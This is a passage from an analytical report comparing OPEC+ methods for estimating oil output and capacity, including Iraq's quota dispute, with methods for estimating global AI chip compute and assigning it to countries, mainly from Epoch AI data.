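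OPEC used the outside estimate, with Iraq's agreement. Iraq's limit was 4.351 million barrels a day, 210,000 below the secondary sources' estimate of 4.561 million. If OPEC had subtracted the same 210,000 from Iraq's own figure, the limit would have been 4.54 million, and Iraq could have met it by pumping only 21,000 barrels a day less than the sources' estimate. This is probably the clearest case of the outside estimates working as OPEC intended.

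The secondary sources' estimate may also have been too high. It was 86,000 above the 4.475 million left after subtracting the double count from Iraq's official figure. The sources relied partly on what officials told them, so their estimate may have included some of the double count. Alternatively, the rest of Iraq's figures may have been too low.

Iraq had responded to the gap between the two figures by halting publication of its usual monthly totals and taking the old tables off its website. When it resumed, with data for May and June 2017, it reported average production of 4.557 million barrels a day. That was 206,000 above the limit and almost exactly what the outside sources had estimated before the deal. Platts had put Iraq's average excess for the first half of the year at only 69,000, so although the periods differ, Iraq's own figures suggested worse compliance than an outside estimate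 did.

By then Iraqi officials were repeatedly arguing that the cuts applied to exports, although OPEC's statement plainly referred to production. Exports in the first half of 2017 were 191,000 barrels a day below their average for the last quarter of 2016, which would be 91 per cent of the promised cut. Measured from October 2016, the deal's baseline month, they had fallen by only 108,000 barrels a day, or 51 per cent. Iraq had accepted the estimators but then disputed what they should estimate. A similar question about what to measure arose in 2026, when Saudi Arabia's figures for supply and production diverged.

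The suspiciously steady 4.36 million barrels a day that the ministry reported from September 2017 was within 10,000 of Iraq's limit.

### The 2026 assessment of capacity

The bigger disputes are over baselines, the starting figures from which OPEC+ calculates quotas. Some members, such as the United Arab Emirates, had invested in new capacity and wanted higher quotas, while several African members could no longer pump as much as their baselines implied. In December 2024 OPEC planned to have three external sources assess capacity by November 2026, according to S&P Global's *OPEC+ retains 3.6 mil b/d of group-wide cuts through 2026* (2025). In May 2025, OPEC+ told the Secretariat to design a method, and ministers approved it on 30 November 2025.

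OPEC+ members did not agree on a single assessor. The group planned to have the Dallas firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton assess 19 of its 22 members. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under US sanctions, objected to an American firm, people involved told Business Recorder (2025), and the sanctions might have made it hard for the firm to work there anyway. An Indian company was to assess Russia and Venezuela. This was presumably Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing, which OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, named alongside DeGolyer when the process ended on 16 November 2026. He called the process independent and objective, according to ПРАЙМ's *ОПЕК провела заключительное совещание по оценке мощностей добычи* (2026).

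Iran chose to have no assessor. According to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), its capacity for 2027 would instead be the secondary sources' estimate of its average output in August, September and October 2026. Iran made this choice before the war. If the fighting held down its output in those months, its baseline will fall too.

OPEC+ therefore won acceptance by giving the objectors a different estimator or a different measure, and one set of baselines now rests on three kinds of evidence. DeGolyer's independence is also open to some question, because it had audited the oil reserves of Saudi Aramco, the kingdom's national oil company, before Aramco's 2019 public share sale. That is normal business for a petroleum consultant, and it gave the firm useful knowledge of Saudi fields, but a suspicious rival might see a conflict of interest.

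The assessments were due to run from January to September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News gave two years for DeGolyer's analysis, but that must include the planning, since OPEC had not signed a contract with the firm by the end of November 2025.

#### What capacity means

OPEC defines maximum sustainable capacity as the highest average crude output that a country could reach within 90 days and then sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance. Nobody can observe this unless the country produces at full capacity for a year, so an assessor has to predict how wells will behave and how quickly engineers can repair or connect equipment. Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the assessments would also take account of planned drilling and new projects, so the assessor has to judge whether those will be finished on time.

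EIA (2025) distinguishes three measures of a country's capacity. The first, nameplate capacity, is everything the country has installed over the years. The second is the output it could reach within a year if nothing went wrong, and the third is the output it could reach within 90 days after allowing for disruptions such as wars and strikes. The EIA calls the second measure "maximum sustainable capacity", but OPEC uses that name for something closer to the third.

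An imaginary country has installed enough wells and pipelines for 5.5 million barrels a day, its nameplate capacity. Because they have aged, they could now deliver only 5.2 million without disruptions, and a bombed pumping station is holding back 400,000 of that. Within 90 days the country could produce 5.2 million if the repair takes two months, but only 4.8 million if it takes four. An honest assessor could therefore change the country's figure by 8 per cent just by changing the expected repair date.

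The EIA's own revisions show the same thing on a larger scale. In December 2025 it updated its definitions and information and raised its estimate of OPEC's 2025 capacity by 370,000 barrels a day, but its estimates of OPEC's actual production hardly changed.

#### Iraq's objection

Reports from late 2026 differ widely on how much capacity Iraq claimed. EconoTimes' *Iraq Seeks Recognition of About Six Million Barrels a Day* (2026) gives a much higher figure than the 5.2 million in earlier reports. If EconoTimes is right, the 5.9 million quota Iraq requested was at least consistent with its claimed capacity.

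| Figure for Iraq | Million barrels a day |
| --- | --- |
| Output in February 2026, secondary sources | 4.2 |
| Capacity, preliminary assessment | 4.9 or 5.0 |
| Capacity claimed by Iraq, earlier reports | 5.2 |
| Quota sought by Iraq | 5.9 |
| Capacity claimed by Iraq, EconoTimes | about 6 |

On 29 November, OPEC+ accepted the assessment's results as a reference for the 2027 baselines but reopened them to discussion. Its statement, quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), noted that some countries had asked for more talks with the consultants, to finish by the end of March 2027. Ministers are to decide on 6 June, or earlier if the market allows. Unusually, the statement listed no quotas for the coming year, and delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that the existing ones would stay in place for the first quarter.

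Iraq had some leverage because OPEC works by consensus, which in effect gives each member a veto, and because Iraq had warned that it might leave if its quota did not rise. Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) reports that a senior Iraqi official then said Baghdad was leaning towards suspending its membership. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that Iraq's oil ministry had denied this. Three days later, Al Ghais dismissed rumours of departures, according to Xinhua's *OPEC chief rejects rumors of "weakened" organization* (2026).

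Other members could not simply dismiss a threat to leave as a bluff. Angola had left in 2024 after receiving a lower production target than it had asked for. The United Arab Emirates left in May 2026, though its reasons may have gone well beyond quotas.

If the consultants raise Iraq's figure by March, they may have received better data about its fields, or the other members may have accepted an estimate a few hundred thousand barrels a day higher to keep Iraq from leaving. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened, because the number would be the same. If an estimate stays open until the country concerned accepts it, it starts to look like a negotiated figure.

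### Why compute is more like capacity than output

Oil output leaves new evidence every month, because someone has to ship, refine or store the barrels. A cargo that trackers miss in May may turn up at a refinery in June. AI chips mostly move before the buyer installs them and may then stay in the same building for years, so an analyst who missed the delivery may not get another chance to notice it.

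Compute holdings also measure what machines could do, whether or not anyone is using them. H100-equivalents are based on peak speeds, so they are something like an oilfield's nameplate capacity, which the EIA avoids using because equipment wears out. A treaty could instead count only chips that work and have electricity, but its estimators would then face the same kind of problem as DeGolyer. For example, if a company had 100,000 H100s in a new data centre that was waiting for a grid connection, a 90-day rule like OPEC's would count them only if the utility was expected to connect the data centre within that time.

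Compute is easier to judge than oil capacity in one respect, because chip makers publish the rated speed of each model. Even after visiting every well in Iraq, DeGolyer would still have to forecast how much the country could produce. Two analysts who agree on how many chips of each type a country has, and on which conversion to use, will get the same total. An inspector could also count the chips, if the country let one in.

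An error in a compute count would also have consequences more like those of an error in capacity than in output. A mistake about one month's oil output affects one month's record, and OPEC can revise it in the next report. A capacity figure helps set quotas for a whole year, and a compute count could determine whether a treaty takes effect. The difference in consequences probably helps explain why Iraq has tolerated outside estimates of its output more readily than the capacity assessment. In February 2026 Iraq's output figure differed from the secondary sources' by only about 1 per cent, though the gap had been wider the year before. The reported gap on capacity was between 200,000 and 1.1 million barrels a day.

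### Whether agreed figures improved compliance

Even figures that every member accepts may not change how much oil members pump. A political scientist tested whether OPEC's quotas had any effect on output between 1982 and 2009. The group as a whole exceeded its quotas 96 per cent of the time. Its nine main members produced on average 10 per cent more than their quotas allowed, an excess of 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009.

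Output didn't follow changes in the quotas, either. Those changes could account for at most 1.8 per cent of the month-to-month variation in the nine members' combined output. This test would miss any adjustments members made before a quota formally changed, so the study also compared how fast 42 oil-producing states, inside and outside OPEC, used up their reserves. OPEC members did so more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the study allowed for oil wealth per person, investment risk, war and other factors. OPEC may still have restrained output slightly, since members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 per cent less than the model predicted, but that gap could also be noise.

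The study did not test whether outside estimates improved compliance, but its figures limit how much they can have helped. OPEC kept within its quotas in 4 per cent of the months from 1982 to 2009, or about 13 months. It was probably relying on outside estimates by 2000. Even if all 13 compliant months fell between 2000 and 2009, OPEC would still have exceeded its quotas in roughly nine months out of ten during that period.

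The excess may have shrunk since then. The secondary sources put OPEC's output 206,000 barrels a day above its quota for the first ten months of 2024, compared with the earlier average of 1.8 million. But the membership had changed, and in a group total, countries that can't reach their quotas offset those that exceed them, so the smaller excess is weak evidence that the estimators improved compliance.

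Agreed figures have let OPEC+ calculate how much each overproducer must later cut to compensate, but they don't ensure that countries make those cuts. The ministerial committee pressed countries to keep their pledges in February 2025, at the meeting that removed the EIA, and two months later it noted that some had still not achieved full compliance and compensation, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *59th Meeting of the Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee* (2025).

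By late 2026, OPEC+ as a whole was producing well below its quotas. In Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), Rystad's Jorge Leon expected the group to enter 2027 more than 2 million barrels a day under them. War was a major reason for the shortfall. In the decades before 2010, too, members that kept to their quotas often did so because of a strike or an accident.

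## Counting the world's AI chips from company accounts

OPEC's secondary sources track barrels of oil, whereas analysts who count AI chips work mostly from financial figures, because a few companies design nearly all the chips and most of those companies publish accounts for investors. These accounts are more useful for estimating a world total than a national one, because for a world total an analyst needs to know that a company sold a chip, but not which country it went to or whether someone later smuggled it elsewhere.

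### From Nvidia's revenue to a chip count

Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's sales database. To count them, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre "compute", which excludes networking equipment. This revenue came to $111 billion from February to October 2025. A little of it comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 per cent as hardware sales.

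The next step is to split the revenue between chip models. In 2025 most of it came from two generations, Hopper (the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell (mainly the B200 and B300). Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by model, but its executives tell investors a good deal about them. For example, Blackwell brought in nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025, and the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell revenue by the quarter to October.

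Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by an average price. Prices are harder to determine than revenue, because large buyers negotiate discounts and Nvidia rarely publishes a list price. Epoch AI collects prices from news reports and analysts, some of whom don't say whether they mean the price of a bare chip or the chip's share of the price of a complete server. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone.

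The evidence suggested a price of $35,000 to $40,000 per chip for the B200 in its usual server rack. Epoch AI extended this range to $33,000 to $42,000, which it describes as "a somewhat unprincipled widening". It added 10 to 20 per cent for the B300, mostly because that chip has more memory, giving a range of $38,000 to $49,000.

The number of chips of each model is therefore

chips = compute revenue × model's share of revenue / average price

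In its January 2026 data, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. At the central price of $43,000, they would bring in about $23.3 billion. A B300's peak speed is 2.53 times an H100's, so each one counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. The table varies the price and keeps the revenue fixed.

| Price of a B300 | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $38,000 | 612,000 | 1.55 million |
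| $43,000 | 541,000 | 1.37 million |
| $49,000 | 475,000 | 1.20 million |

If the price is 14 per cent above the central figure, the estimated count is 12 per cent lower. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the quarter is slightly wider, from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, presumably because it also allows for mistakes in the revenue split.

Those mistakes can change the estimate of total compute even if the revenue and prices are right. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, $1 billion buys about 39,000 Hopper chips, which count as 39,000 H100-equivalents. The same money buys about 23,000 B300s, which count as 59,000 H100-equivalents, or about 88,000 H20s, which count as only 13,000. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls.

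### Nvidia's own totals as a check

Chip analysts can occasionally check their estimates against something close to a true figure, which estimators of oil output don't have. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped through October, excluding China. He gave 6 million for Blackwell, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the usual count is 3 million.

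| Shipments through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's statement | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100-equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The model comes within 2 per cent on the number of chips partly because its two errors offset each other. They offset less well in compute, since each missing Blackwell counts for two and a half surplus Hoppers. (The last row assumes that every Blackwell counts as 2.53. If Nvidia also sold many of the weaker B100, the gap in compute is smaller.)

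Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which probably explains only part of the gap. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each, enough to buy roughly 210,000 Blackwells at $40,000. That is less than half of the missing 460,000, so Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions.

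The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than an independent match would be, because the model was adjusted to fit Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in January the team found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back almost to where it had started. Fitting a model to a known total is a sensible way to get a good estimate, but the total can then no longer be used to test the model independently.

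The Blackwell comparison is more informative because Epoch AI did not adjust its model to match that total. It suggests that the model's 90% intervals are too narrow. The upper ends of the intervals for every Blackwell chip and quarter sum to 2.97 million, and Nvidia's figure is slightly above even that, although Huang may have rounded it.

Nvidia also supplied both the revenue and the totals being compared, so sales missing from its accounts could be missing from both. The company has little obvious reason to hide sales from investors, and hiding them would be a serious legal risk. But an AI treaty might give Nvidia, or its government, new reasons to disclose less.

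Huang's totals also don't cover Nvidia's sales to China. This hardly affects the world figure, because the chips Nvidia designed for China account for only about 3 per cent of its compute in Epoch AI's January data. The gap matters much more for estimating China's share.

### Companies that disclose less

Google has mostly bought its TPUs from Broadcom, which does the detailed design and orders the manufacturing. Google doesn't publish how many it buys, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Its executives indicated that custom AI chips made up around 65 per cent of this, or $13 billion, and networking products the rest. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google, based partly on what outside analysts say.

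TPUs had no market price, since Google was the only direct buyer. Epoch AI therefore adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. If a chip costs *c* to make and the seller's gross margin is *m*, its price is *c* / (1 − *m*). A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a margin of 50 per cent and $14,300 at 65 per cent, the ends of the range Epoch AI considers plausible. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000, while other published estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

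Epoch AI also has to guess which TPU versions Broadcom was making in each quarter, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so. In January 2026, after experts commented on its first version, it assumed faster switches to new models and lower profit margins for Broadcom. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 per cent, but its estimate of their total compute rose by 36 per cent. A treaty that used these estimates to count compute would have had to raise its TPU figure by the same 36 per cent, although Broadcom's reported revenue had not changed.

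Splitting Broadcom's revenue is getting harder. In September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive said that shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic were increasing, along with custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Errors in the TPU estimate also matter more now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That quarter added nearly two thirds as much TPU compute as Epoch AI had counted from late 2022 to October 2025.

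Amazon provided the best test of estimating chip numbers without good disclosure. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, its main AI chip at the time. The evidence included satellite images of two large data centres, statements from Amazon, and guesses about the share of the total at those sites. Epoch wrote in a note in the data that it was relatively confident the true number was above 2 million. On 5 February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed".

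Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about 1.8 times too high. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's number, so this part of the third-party estimate is now a company's self-report. The correction removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents, which was less than 4 per cent of the world total because Trainium2 makes up a fairly small share. A similar mistake about Nvidia would have been far more serious. Amazon didn't have to publish the figure, and without it the overestimate might still be in the database.

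AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together. It said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025 Epoch AI had to assume that they made up 25 to 40 per cent of AMD's data-centre revenue.

Some Chinese companies disclose more than others. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves roughly 110,000 AI chips. In this case, the chip's speed is harder to establish than the number sold, because public sources differ on it.

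Huawei is a much larger producer but reveals much less. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and instead weighs other people's estimates. The main estimates for 2025 came from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, and Bernstein, an investment research firm. The US Commerce Department gave a far lower number, which may include only chips made entirely within China. The last column below shows all of these estimates converted at Epoch AI's rates.

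| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for both | | about 150,000 at most |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | about 530,000 |

Epoch AI stays close to SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is far more detailed and because Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis's knowledge of semiconductors. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, which excludes Bernstein's estimate. That interval is hard to justify when Huawei's true output is unknown and choosing one analyst over the other changes the estimate by 160,000. Epoch AI warns users not to take its ranges for the number of Huawei chips too literally. The dispute has little effect on the world total, since Huawei made up roughly 4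 per cent of the compute sold in 2025.

### What SemiAnalysis sells

SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter and sells its more detailed data to subscribers. Its products include an "Accelerator Industry Model" (an accelerator is an AI chip) and a "Datacenter Industry Model". Its public articles contain many estimates that other analysts use, such as estimates of chip prices, server costs and Huawei's production.

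SemiAnalysis gives some information to paying clients first. It wrote that in early August 2025 it told subscribers to its accelerator model that it had seen large increases in 2026 TPU orders in the supply chain. In early September it reported that Anthropic would want at least 1 million TPUs, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October. This suggests that SemiAnalysis has industry sources that readers of company accounts lack. But SemiAnalysis chose the example itself, in an article that also promoted its subscriptions, and a fair test would include its forecasts that turned out wrong.

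Outsiders can examine little of how SemiAnalysis reaches its numbers. Epoch AI notes that the outside analysts it uses for Cambricon, SemiAnalysis among them, don't publish their underlying models. Epoch AI had to measure the bars in a published chart to find out how SemiAnalysis thought Trainium production had changed from quarter to quarter. But Epoch AI's own code for Nvidia, AMD and Google is public, so a government that doubted the price used for a B300 could enter another price and see how the total changed.

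An estimate with open code can still be wrong, as the Trainium figure showed. SemiAnalysis may well have better information about factories and orders. Analysts often rely on confidential contacts, as OPEC's secondary sources do, but a government that dislikes the resulting estimate then has no way to find any mistakes in it.

### Checking the count against memory and packaging

Analysts can also compare a chip count with the supply of parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the three main ones: logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut processors; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does nearly all of the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. If analysts count more chips than the world's memory and packaging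 could have supported, the count must be too high or the supply estimate too low.

To estimate demand for components, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each type by the parts each chip needs. A B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI then adds the parts lost in failed packaging and those in unsold chips. It also dates the demand earlier than the chips' sale, because packaging begins around eight weeks before. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for components compares the result with supply, which it estimates from manufacturers' revenue, statements about market size, and reports of factory capacity.

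In 2025 the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value and 87 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging. If Epoch AI had missed more than about 11 per cent of these companies' chips, evenly across all types, the chips would have needed more memory than Epoch estimates was available. The supply of logic wafers does not usefully limit the count, because AI chips used only about a tenth of the advanced wafers.

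The memory limit is too loose to settle the disagreement over Blackwell. If all 460,000 missing chips were B300s, each with 288 gigabytes of memory at $15 per gigabyte, they would have needed about $2 billion of memory. Epoch AI leaves roughly $3.5 billion of 2025 memory unassigned, which would be enough for them.

Overcounting is harder to detect this way. If Epoch AI counted too many chips, the actual chips used less memory than it estimated, and the rest could have gone to other companies or into storage. Reports that memory makers had sold out for the year make a large overcount less likely, but they don't show whose chips used the memory.

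This calculation uses the chip counts, so it is only partly independent of them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that any error in the sales figures carries over. It puts the chance that estimated demand exceeded supply in 2025 at about zero for packaging and 5 per cent for memory, allowing for uncertainty in both supply and demand, so the counts are physically possible.

Other analysts' packaging estimates are a useful comparison, although most don't explain their methods. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. For Google's chips that year, JP Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers and Epoch AI estimated 51,000, but JP Morgan's figure covers everything that Broadcom makes and may include chips for Meta.

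After the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which allowed a better check. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided the loss by its estimate of the production cost per chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Separate reports gave the same range. This supports, at least for an older and simpler chip, the production-cost method that Epoch AI also needs for TPUs.

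Tracking chip parts can also reveal activity that accounts of finished-chip sales would show much later, if at all. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36 per cent of high-bandwidth memory was unaccounted for after Epoch AI subtracted the four American companies' use. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them 7 million memory stacks that December.

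### The world total and how fast it grows

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025. In early January 2026, its first release, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, had put the total at more than 15 million, using Nvidia accounts that ran only through October.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals cover one chip model in one quarter, so they don't directly give an interval for the total. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a wrong price for the B300 would bias every quarter's estimate in the same direction. The widest reasonable range assumes that all the errors go in the same direction. In the January 2026 data, the medians of the rows with intervals add up to 16.2 million, the low ends to 13.1 million, and the high ends to 19.9 million. Scaling the 20 million total in the same proportions gives a range of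 roughly 16 to 24.5 million.

Even this range doesn't allow for a mistake like the one about Trainium2, which had no interval in the January data. Epoch AI also omits several smaller chip families, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Intel, and thinks that together they provide less than 10 per cent of world compute. It doesn't subtract retired chips, which raises its total, but most of the compute is too new for this to matter much.

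A chip that a company has sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Counting only running chips, rather than all chips sold, lowers the total by about as much as the gap between the estimate and the low end of its error range.

Growth figures need similar care, because some describe total capacity and others describe new sales. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that total computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But it had fitted that trend to the compute sold each quarter, so the figure is for growth in sales. In October 2026, it made clearer that it was measuring quarterly additions. These had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold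 in 2023.

The table below compares the two kinds of growth, in millions of H100-equivalents. The figures before 2025 are sums of Epoch AI's January data, with its later correction for Trainium2. The 2025 sales figure is the difference between the last two totals.

| Year | Sold during the year | Total sold by year-end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 |

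Sales in 2025 were about 2.5 times those of 2024, while the cumulative total tripled. The total grew faster because sales had risen so steeply before 2025 that sales in that year were about twice all earlier sales combined. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the total's growth rate will gradually fall to match it.

The growth rate also depends on what the analyst measures. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared raw computing speed with the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Raw speed grew 2.6-fold over the year, while agent capacity grew 4.6-fold. H100-equivalents reflect only raw speed, so they miss much of the growth in agent capacity.

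At such rates, the date of a count matters about as much as its error range. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, companies sold more than 20 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, and the total passed 40 million by the end of September. They would have sold about a fifth of that total from July to September. But Nvidia's most recent accounts ended in July when Epoch AI published its growth estimate at the end of October.

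## Deciding which country holds the chips

A treaty would need a rule for crediting each AI chip to a country, because even an exact count of the world's chips would not give national totals. Analysts currently use different rules and evidence, and their estimates of China's share of world compute range from just over 5 per cent to 15 per cent.

### Location, ownership and use

A location rule credits a chip to the country where it physically is. An ownership rule credits it to the home country of the company that owns it, and a use rule to the home country of the company whose AI models it trains or runs. All three rules credit most chips to the same country, but they give different results for some.

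| Case | Location | Ownership | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company's data centre in Malaysia, running the company's own models | Malaysia | United States | United States |
| Chinese company renting a US company's chips in Malaysia | Malaysia | United States | China |
| Nvidia chips that smugglers brought into China | China | China | China |
| Nvidia chips in a Hong Kong warehouse, waiting to enter mainland China | Hong Kong | Depends on who has bought them | Nobody |

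Companies often rent chips in other countries. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has access to a large cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor through Oracle, an American cloud company. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, treats this cluster as the biggest uncertainty among the foreign sites it considers. If Oracle owns the chips, and Malaysia counted by location, the United States by ownership and China by use, the world total would include them three times. If the governments wanted small totals instead, Malaysia could exclude chips owned by foreigners, the United States could exclude chips located abroad, and China could exclude chips its companies only rent, so no country would count them. The dispute over Nigerian condensate was also about a definition, but it affected only one country's total.

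The rules for deciding which country holds the chips agree on smuggled chips, but these chips are hard to find. Nvidia may record a sale to a company in Singapore or Malaysia when the chips are running in China.

Stored chips can be numerous enough to matter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware had earlier described a stalemate in which US regulators required Chinese buyers to use these chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about half of what China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Hong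 Kong belongs to China but has its own customs statistics, so even a rule that assigns chips by location would have to specify whether Hong Kong counts as part of China.

A rule that assigns chips by ownership also has to define who owns them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, much of it for data centres in Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that the people behind Megaspeed's network of holding companies may have ties to China. Megaspeed's chips would count as Singapore's under a rule based on registration, but might count as China's under one based on who ultimately controls the company. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria and credits joint ventures to the main technology company. That works for research, but a government would probably object if this method lowered its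 country's share by a few percentage points.

Many governments care about who can build advanced AI. A rule based on who uses the chips comes closest to measuring that, but it has the least public evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers only five developers, all American. It estimates that OpenAI could use 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them owned by cloud companies. That figure excludes the chips Microsoft owns and uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise it by up to about a quarter. If a German bank uses an American model, the chips running the model for the bank could count as American or German, depending on whether the rule treats the developer or its customer as the user.

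### Three estimates of China's share

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by calculating total world sales from company accounts and dividing them among buyers. For the large American cloud companies, it combines analysts' estimates, the companies' capital spending, and Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. For China, it adds up the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls, 10 to 20 per cent of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the controls began in October 2022, and all of Huawei's AI chips.

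On this basis, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of world compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That would be roughly 1.1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold. The figure excludes smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's estimates for nine of those makers add up to about 204,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise China's share by about one percentage point.

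In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second set of national shares, this time from customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so analysts can follow them from there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Because customs records track where goods go, the method comes close to a location rule.

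According to 何, China's share was about 18 per cent by number of chips. Together, the two shares imply that the average AI chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere, because many Chinese buyers had to settle for slower models.

Customs codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, according to Tom's Hardware, so an analyst has to judge from values and routes which shipments contain AI chips. Customs records are also governments' self-reports, though officials don't compile them with a compute treaty in mind. They are easier to check than a ministry's announcement because two governments usually record each shipment, and a false entry by one may not match the other's record.

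The two datasets also differ for the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of world compute at the end of 2025, and xAI and CoreWeave, also American, owned about another 7 per cent. American companies therefore owned at least 78 per cent, while 72 per cent was located in the country according to the customs data. The dates don't match exactly, but a gap in this direction makes sense because the big American cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

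*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives an older estimate, in which China has 15 per cent of the total performance of 500 AI supercomputers and the United States has about 75 per cent. Pilz and colleagues compiled their list of systems from company announcements, web searches and existing lists, and recorded where each one was. They included only systems that had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when they began operating.

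The main limitation is coverage, since the list contains only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Pilz and colleagues believe that the distribution is still broadly representative. It may be, but a modest difference in coverage would be enough to distort it. Suppose that China's true share was 10 per cent and that the list included 16 per cent of China's capacity but 10 per cent of everyone else's. China's apparent share would then be

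(0.16 × 10) / (0.16 × 10 + 0.10 × 90) ≈ 15 per cent.

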